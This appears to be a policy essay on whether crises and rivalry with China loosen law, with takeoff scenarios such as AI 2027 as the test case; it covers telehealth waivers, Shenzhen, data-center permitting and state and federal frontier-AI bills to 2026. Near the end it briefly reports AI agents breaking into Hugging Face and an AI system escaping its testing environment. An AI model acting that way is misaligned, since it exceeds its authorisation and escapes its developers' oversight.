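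Few legal changes have had such a rapid effect. Doctors and patients already had phones, computers and a strong reason to avoid waiting rooms, so the payment rule was one of the last obstacles. This supports the view that removing a legal barrier can matter a great deal when the technology is ready. But the waiver changed how doctors saw their patients without changing who was responsible for their care.

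Several other rules changed at the same time. Nearly every state made it easier for doctors licensed elsewhere to treat its residents, usually through an emergency order from the governor. The federal government stopped penalizing doctors who used ordinary video apps that didn't meet privacy rules, and it let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never met in person. Officials required little more than a valid licence in another state or an honest effort to protect privacy.

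| Rule waived in 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Medicare patients must go to a rural clinic for telehealth | Congress made an exception for mental health care permanent and kept renewing the rest; the waiver lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 |
| Doctors need a licence in the patient's state | Most emergency waivers ended; some states, such as Arizona, created a simpler registration |
| Video apps must meet federal privacy rules | The waiver ended in 2023 |
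| Doctors must see patients in person before prescribing controlled drugs remotely | Officials repeatedly extended the waiver |

Patients and doctors had come to depend on the waivers that lasted. The licensing waivers had weaker support from the people who controlled them, since state medical boards and local doctors had reasons to want the old rules back. An AI system with millions of patients might similarly be able to keep a temporary exemption, while one still in a small trial when its waiver expired would be easier to stop.

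No foreign rival caused any of these changes. The pandemic shows that fear of immediate harm can move officials at least as quickly as fear of another country. But the pandemic also made governments stricter in other areas, as they closed businesses, restricted travel and required masks.

### Shenzhen and its imitators

Shenzhen is the most famous success among special economic zones. China created the zone in August 1980 on land next to Hong Kong, when the area had roughly 300,000 residents. Rivalry had some influence, because many people from the region had fled across the border to Hong Kong, where wages were much higher, and local leaders wanted to give residents a reason to stay.

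Many rules of the planned economy did not apply in the zone. Foreigners could own companies outright, pay 15% income tax and import machinery without customs duty. Employers could hire workers on contracts and dismiss them, while state companies elsewhere usually gave people jobs for life. In December 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a piece of land, although the constitution still prohibited such transfers. The national legislature amended the constitution to allow them four months later, and the practice then spread to the rest of the country.

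China also added a control by fencing the zone off from the rest of the country and requiring Chinese citizens to get a permit to enter. The government formally abolished that boundary only in 2018.

From 1980 to 1984 Shenzhen's economy grew by about 58% a year, according to the World Bank economist Douglas Zhihua Zeng. That is faster than the 50% in Alexander's illustration of full automation, and at that rate an economy becomes about six times as large in four years. But Shenzhen started with less than a thousandth of China's output, and it could draw money, machines and workers from outside, while a whole country can't add to its workforce by moving its own workers around.

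China opened three other zones at about the same time, with similar privileges. In the same four years Zhuhai grew by 32% a year, Xiamen by 13% and Shantou by 9%, slightly below the national average. The legal exemptions therefore can't explain most of Shenzhen's lead. Shenzhen's location next to Hong Kong, whose manufacturers were looking for cheaper land and labor, explains it much better.

Even Shenzhen took years to fill with industry. It had well over a million residents by 1990 and more than 17 million by 2020. The robot zones in *AI 2027*'s race ending are overcrowded within about 18 months. Robots might build much faster than people, so Shenzhen's slower growth doesn't rule this out. But it suggests that waiving the rules would be only the first step, and that a zone in an empty desert would lack a neighbor like Hong Kong, which made Shenzhen rich.

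Most zones have done much worse. Counting failures is difficult because some zones never open, some attract only a few companies and others merely move jobs from nearby towns. India's national auditor found in 2014 that only 152 of the 392 zones the government had formally established were operating. A World Bank team used satellite images of night lights to study 346 zones in 22 countries and found that, on average, they had grown no faster than the countries around them. Governments had generally offered tax breaks and easier rules in these zones, so legal privileges alone rarely attract an industry.

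AI companies might avoid the usual reason for failure, because they would arrive with money and a definite plan. They would still need electricity, roads, water, a supply of parts and confidence that the exemption would last. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let private zones write many of their own rules, and one of them, Próspera, attracted a company offering an experimental gene therapy. A new government repealed the law in 2022, and the country's supreme court later ruled the zones unconstitutional. Próspera's developers responded with a claim for about $10.7 billion. A robot factory would face a similar risk if politicians who had campaigned against it won the next election.

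The United States already has nearly 200 active foreign-trade zones, under a 1934 law. A company in one can import parts and delay paying customs duty until its goods enter the American market, and it pays no duty if it exports them. Labor, environmental and building laws still apply. Many American car plants operate in these zones, so a plant that an AI company converted to make robots might already be in one and still need every ordinary permit. Recent proposals for special compute zones would require much broader legal powers.

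### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that wars and depressions made the American government permanently more powerful, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion in the deregulation scenarios. In an emergency, people demand action, and officials prefer orders and controls to taxes because the costs are harder to see. When the emergency ends, the government gives up some of its new powers but not all of them, a pattern Higgs calls a ratchet. New agencies, the businesses that benefit from them, court decisions and changed public expectations keep the government more powerful than it would have been without the crisis.

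The history of the Defense Production Act fits Higgs's argument well. The controls of 1942 largely disappeared by 1947, returned in 1950, and partly survive as powers that a president can use against AI companies. Price controls fit less well, since the government removed them after both wars. But Higgs is most interested in the government's authority, so a power that officials rarely use still counts.

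His thesis explains less about rules that a crisis removes. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, during years of high inflation and slow growth, and the changes lasted. Much of the growth of American government came from programs that Congress created in peacetime, such as Medicare in 1965. Government can therefore grow without a crisis, and a crisis does not always make it grow.

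The wartime record is also consistent with both views. Officials removed rules that slowed military suppliers while restricting what everyone else could buy, build and charge. Even the contract waiver increased the government's power by giving officials more freedom to choose suppliers and terms. Higgs's argument would suggest a similar mixture if the United States raced China to superintelligence. A favored AI company might get land, electricity and quick contracts, while its competitors lost access to chips and its researchers lost the freedom to publish or leave.

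The space race is a useful check because the rivalry was intense but the rivals did not fight a major war with each other. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Congress created NASA within ten months and spent heavily on science education. It also let NASA use flexible contracts called "other transactions", which later became the model for the Pentagon contract in *AI 2027*. Rivalry again loosened purchasing rules, but its main results were a new agency and a larger budget.

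These precedents differ most in how widely people agreed there was an emergency. Congress acted within days after Pearl Harbor and within weeks in the pandemic, when the danger was obvious and most people agreed that the government should respond. The pipeline took years because half the Senate opposed the exemption. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, most voters want to stop the technology the zones are meant to expand, so the pipeline is the better guide to how long Congress might take. An attack or a sudden military threat from China could change that quickly.

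The table matches each scenario's legal assumption with the precedent closest to it.

| Scenario | Assumption about the law | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Governments waive red tape for factory zones that fill within about 18 months | Shenzhen, from 1980 | Shenzhen grew over decades, next to Hong Kong and under a government with no elections to lose |
| *Situational Awareness* | Washington lifts permit rules so that companies can power a huge AI cluster | The Alaska pipeline act of 1973 | Congress exempted one project, after officials had finished the environmental study |
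| *AI as Normal Technology* | Governments keep most safety rules despite rivalry | Labor laws in the Second World War | Those laws mostly raised costs or allowed permits, while some rules forbid AI from doing a job at all |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The United States and China license chips and inspect each other's data centers | Wartime allocation of scarce materials | In wartime each government controlled its own companies and let no rival inspect them |
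| *AI Scenarios 2030*, Take-Off | The US government and leading companies jointly control access to the best AI | Industry committees with antitrust protection | Officials used the committees to increase production, not to decide which allies and citizens could use a technology |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Regulators approve very effective treatments much faster | The telehealth waivers of 2020 | The waivers changed how doctors reached patients, not the evidence a new treatment needs |
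| "Decentralised mayhem" | Governments ban open models after a wave of attacks | The production and building controls of 1942 | Officials could ration steel, but nobody can recall a model that people have already copied |

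## Whether competition with China has loosened AI law since 2025

Since January 2025 the US government has justified much of its AI policy by the need to stay ahead of other countries, above all China. The period is therefore a mild test of the premise, common to several takeoff scenarios, that rivalry loosens the law. By December 2026 federal permits for data centers were somewhat easier to get, but the companies that develop the most advanced AI faced more rules than they had two years earlier. Some rules on medical work had loosened and others had tightened, for reasons that had little to do with China.

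### Permits for data centers

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*, by the law firm White & Case, quotes the plan's claim that environmental permitting and other rules "make it almost impossible to build" digital infrastructure. On 23 July President Trump signed an order meant to speed up permitting, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of power, and the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that supply them.

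Most of the order is about procedure. It tells agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which are types of action that normally do little environmental harm and so don't need a detailed study under NEPA, the federal environmental review law. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA review. A company building a $10 billion data center could therefore receive almost $5 billion in federal loans or grants without the aid itself requiring a review. Officials can hold one endangered-species consultation covering ten years of common construction work, instead of one for each project.

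The order speeds up processing but does not grant the kind of waiver that *AI 2027* describes. All statutes still apply, and agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". For example, the Environmental Protection Agency can rewrite its regulations under the Clean Air Act, but it generally has to take public comments first, and opponents can sue.

NEPA also applies only to federal agency decisions, so it doesn't affect a company that builds on private land with private money and needs no federal permit. That company still needs local zoning approval and a grid connection, and the order doesn't change those requirements.

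Congress enacted one shortcut for environmental reviews in July 2025, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law. If a developer pays 125% of a review's expected cost, the government must finish a short review within six months or a full one within a year. The fee is trivial for a data center worth billions of dollars. But pipelines, mines and highways can use the option on the same terms, so it is hard to attribute to the AI race.

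### Zones, built and proposed

The nearest thing to a special economic zone for AI is on federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. President Biden had already ordered agencies in January 2025 to lease federal land for AI data centers, on condition that developers also supplied new clean power. Trump's July order revoked Biden's but kept federal land available for data centers, without the clean power condition.

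The think tank IFP has proposed going further with "special compute zones". The government would ease environmental review and other obstacles to data centers of around five gigawatts, and in return the companies would accept strict security. Unlike the zones in *AI 2027*, these would house chips rather than robot factories and would keep most labor and product law in place.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the broadest federal waiver proposal, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let an AI company ask the White House science office for two years of relief from a federal rule, renewable for up to ten years in total. That would supply part of the legal step missing from *AI 2027*, though only for federal rules. Congress had considered bills of this kind by June 2026, but few AI bills had moved toward becoming law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

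These changes most closely match Leopold Aschenbrenner's agenda in *Situational Awareness*, and he has gotten part of what he wanted on NEPA and federal land. The cluster he projects for 2030 would need a thousand times the 100 megawatts that qualify a data center for Trump's order, so the help so far is small compared with what he thinks the country needs.

China may have had little to do with it, however. The administration also eased permits for coal, oil and mining, and it would probably have wanted faster permits for data centers even if China had no AI industry. It also seems unlikely to have feared Chinese AI above everything else, because on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are well suited to AI, to approved Chinese customers.

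Comparing approvals for AI data centers with those for equally large projects unrelated to AI could separate the two explanations. If approvals speed up much more for the data centers, the race is probably part of the reason. A statute exempting a named AI site from NEPA, like the one for the Alaska pipeline, would be stronger evidence because it would require persuading half the Senate rather than one president.

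### Attempts to override state laws

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the main federal rule on AI developers, a 2023 executive order in which Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. Three days later Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI official policy. The revocation is the clearest case since 2025 of a rule on developers being removed in the name of competition. It was also the easiest kind of rule to remove, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress.

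State laws have been much harder to remove. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies pulled ahead. Senators negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew, worried that it would block laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

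That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was, because even Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once the deal had failed. Still, the party that controlled both chambers could not find the votes for its own proposal, and competition with China was one of its main arguments for the moratorium.

The White House tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, where one might expect an appeal to national security to work best, but Republican leaders left the measure out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". It also describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the question, partly funded by donors who want states to act because Congress is slow.

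On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, citing "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in the technology. The order could not cancel any state's law, because overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. Instead it set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome. Some states could also lose federal broadband money. New York's governor still signed a new AI law about a week later.

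### What the states passed

By summer 2026, three large states had laws regulating developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The table compares these laws with a federal proposal from June 2026. Most of the details come from the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

| | Time to report a serious safety incident | Independent audits | Largest fine | Status |
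|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required | $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 15 days | Every six months, starting within a year | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |

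Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three states acted after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and two acted after Trump threatened to sue. If pressure to compete with China were strong enough to remove rules on AI companies, these state laws would have been obvious targets.

But the laws are mild. CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated its removal before signing the bill. None of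 the state laws that passed requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

So competition may have limited how strict the laws became without preventing them, but the pattern also has more ordinary explanations. AI companies lobby hard in states where they employ many people, and governors may doubt that their officials could judge a model's safety. In his 2024 veto message, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. It is hard to tell how much China mattered without knowing what legislators said in private. An easier test is to watch what happens to the strict proposals if Chinese companies fall further behind. If competition mattered, the bans that failed in 2024 and 2025 should become easier to pass as the pressure to race eases.

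The laws also do little to support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion, because a company can comply with all three and still release models as quickly as before.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which combined preemption with new federal rules. One of its findings is that AI development affects "international competitiveness" and so needs uniform federal oversight. Obernolte and Trahan thus used competition to justify federal rules, whereas supporters of preemption in 2025 had used it to argue for almost no rules.

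The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not affect general laws, such as those on fraud, or laws on how people use AI after its release, so a state could still ban AI from practising medicine. The draft would mainly block the three frontier laws and a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Courts would have to decide some cases in between. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children regulates a product, but a company may have to change how it trains the model to comply.

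In exchange, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors to check how they manage catastrophic risks. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, almost three quarters of the annual revenue of a company just above that threshold. State attorneys general could help enforce the audit rules.

The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The definition doesn't say which benefits count. A company might argue that staying ahead of China is a benefit large enough to justify considerable danger, and an auditor would have no obvious rule for rejecting that argument. Race pressure could then influence the audit's result, even though Congress had tightened the law.

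Both the audit requirement and the preemption would expire after three years. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the first audits would be due by January 2028 and the last around the end of 2029, about five in total. In the AI Futures Project's latest update, from November 2026, every forecaster thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed down. If they are right, the states would lose their power over AI development for most of the period when it mattered, and the federal auditors might still be getting their licences during the first year of that period.

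The draft met broad opposition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and industry groups also opposed it. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it". The institute opposed the bill as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

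LawAI also notes that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with essentially nothing. Supporters of preemption later became willing to offer more, and that change is probably the best evidence in this dispute. Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium, was offering audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections a year later. An appeal to competition with China had not been enough by itself to get rid of state laws.

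The sponsors introduced the developer rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research. That would close a gap in the June draft, which could miss a well-funded laboratory that had little revenue because it had nothing to sell.

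### Enforcement and delay in Europe

The European Union is further behind in AI than China is, so fear of losing ground ought to have a strong effect there, but its record is mixed. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In November 2025, though, the Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

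The Commission presented the delay as part of a campaign to make European business more competitive, which fits the race premise. But it also had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The delay postpones the rules without repealing them. If the Commission asks for more time after the standards arrive, competitiveness will look like the real motive.

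Europe chose to ease its rules for ordinary businesses that use AI while keeping its new powers over the companies that build the largest models. Most of those companies are American, so strict enforcement does relatively little harm to European industry. It might also delay the arrival of better models in Europe, which would matter to a government that wants to adopt AI quickly.

### Therapy, prescriptions and medical software

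Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and AI may not make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, though therapists can still use it for scheduling and notes. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Legislators worried that chatbots would give vulnerable people dangerous advice. Competition with China gave them no reason to hold back, because an American chatbot that treats depression does not obviously add to national power.

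The Healthy Technology Act, a bill to loosen the rules, has made less progress. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025, and it would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. An earlier version from 2023 died without a vote. Through its arrangement with Doctronic, Utah has allowed a small part of what the bill proposes without waiting for Congress.

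The Food and Drug Administration relaxed some of its own rules in January 2026, when it issued new guidance on software that advises doctors. Its 2022 guidance had treated most programs that give a single recommendation as medical devices. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against some of them when only one option makes clinical sense, provided the doctor can check the reasoning. A developer of such a program can skip a review that might have taken months. The legal barrier fell only for software that leaves the decision to a licensed doctor.

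Narayanan and Kapoor's account describes this area better than the race scenarios do, because officials decided rule by rule, mostly according to how much harm a mistake could cause. *AI 2027* also fits what happened, since its governments keep the approval rules for medicines.

Competition with China could still loosen medical regulation. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, warned that the United States was falling behind China in biotechnology and recommended simpler routes to market for familiar kinds of products. Chinese companies can often begin human trials sooner than American ones. The warnings have so far led only to recommendations, but if Congress shortened drug approval and gave China as the reason, the exception for medicine in *AI 2027* would start to look wrong.

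### From voluntary testing to calls for a slowdown

The administration began to change course on AI developers before the incidents of summer 2026. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which asks officials to design a framework in which companies would give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp turn. The order partly restores the kind of government access that Trump had cancelled 16 months earlier.

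The companies don't have to take part. The order says that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence or other permission for new models. It opens by praising the administration for cutting bureaucracy, and the law firm Lathrop GPM, in *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, interprets the order as reinforcing the view that excessive regulation must not stifle AI. An administration official later said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

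The order nearly came out stricter. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the American lead is about six months, as Kokotajlo estimates, 90 days would have been half of it and 30 days is a sixth. Officials worried about China would have had reason to prefer the shorter period, but so would companies that wanted to start selling sooner.

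"Voluntary" cooperation may also be less voluntary than it seems, because an AI company that saw the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk might hesitate to refuse a request from the National Security Agency.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it that week, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. She also said that the country needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries. Competition is usually an argument against regulation, but she used it to argue for guardrails. Her argument has some force, because an American model that attacks American companies gives the country little advantage over China, and a public that distrusts AI may refuse to let anyone use it.

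The AI company employees' letter on pacing AI development came out within days of the bill. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Unlike the company leaders in *AI 2027*, who ask why they should stop when they are winning, these leaders had at least begun to ask for limits while still ahead.

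Congress didn't follow them quickly. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no fast route to a law. Some House Democrats wanted to delay a September recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. This slow response closely matches *AI 2027*, in which legislators become alarmed after a leak but pass no law that stops AI. The scenario deserves credit for that, although Congress's slowness also frustrated the White House each time it asked for preemption.

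In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposes requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside the companies, and letting the government block a risky training run. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

The wait is the most novel part because it would apply inside the company, where the June order imposes no requirements. Two 90-day waits would use up the whole six-month lead if China kept going at full speed. Kokotajlo would reply that Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress and would slow down too. Unlike the agreement in *AI 2040*, Amodei's domestic legislation would not need Chinese consent, so the United States could find out whether Kokotajlo is right without first signing a treaty.

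David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that powerful companies bend to their own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes the rules, since evaluators and assessments cost Anthropic a smaller share of its revenue than they would cost a new rival. It applies less well to the waiting period, because the leading company has the most to lose from pausing for three months while others catch up, and a company without a much stronger model would not have to wait.

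Sacks's charge is about competition among American companies. Opponents of regulation have several arguments, and most of them, like this one, don't depend on China.

Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the differences between states. Trump could veto a strict law, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

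A vote on government power to block training runs would be the hardest test yet of the premise that fear of losing to China keeps officials from slowing AI development. Every law that states have passed since 2025 lets American companies keep their pace, so legislators have never had to choose openly between safety and the lead over China. If such a bill passed while Chinese models were only a few months behind, *AI 2027* would seem to have overstated officials' fear of losing that lead. Whether a defeat supported the scenario would depend on the reasons for it. Republicans who had supported audits but rejected the waiting period because of China, for example, would be behaving much as the scenario predicts.
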